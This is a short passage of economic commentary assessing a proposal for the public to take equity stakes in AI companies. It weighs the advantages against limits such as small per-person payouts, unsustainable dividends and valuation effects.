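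Taking shares has an advantage over taxing profits because it works even if a company isn't profitable yet. If AI eventually replaces most human work, the public would own part of what replaced it. But $1,000 a year is about $19 a week, which is little help to a clerk who has lost a job paying $900 a week. Companies that make no profit also can't pay a 5 percent dividend for long, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay it. The $7 trillion valuation assumes that investors would pay as much for the companies after the government had taken half. They might well pay less, since a government that has imposed a one-time tax could do it again.
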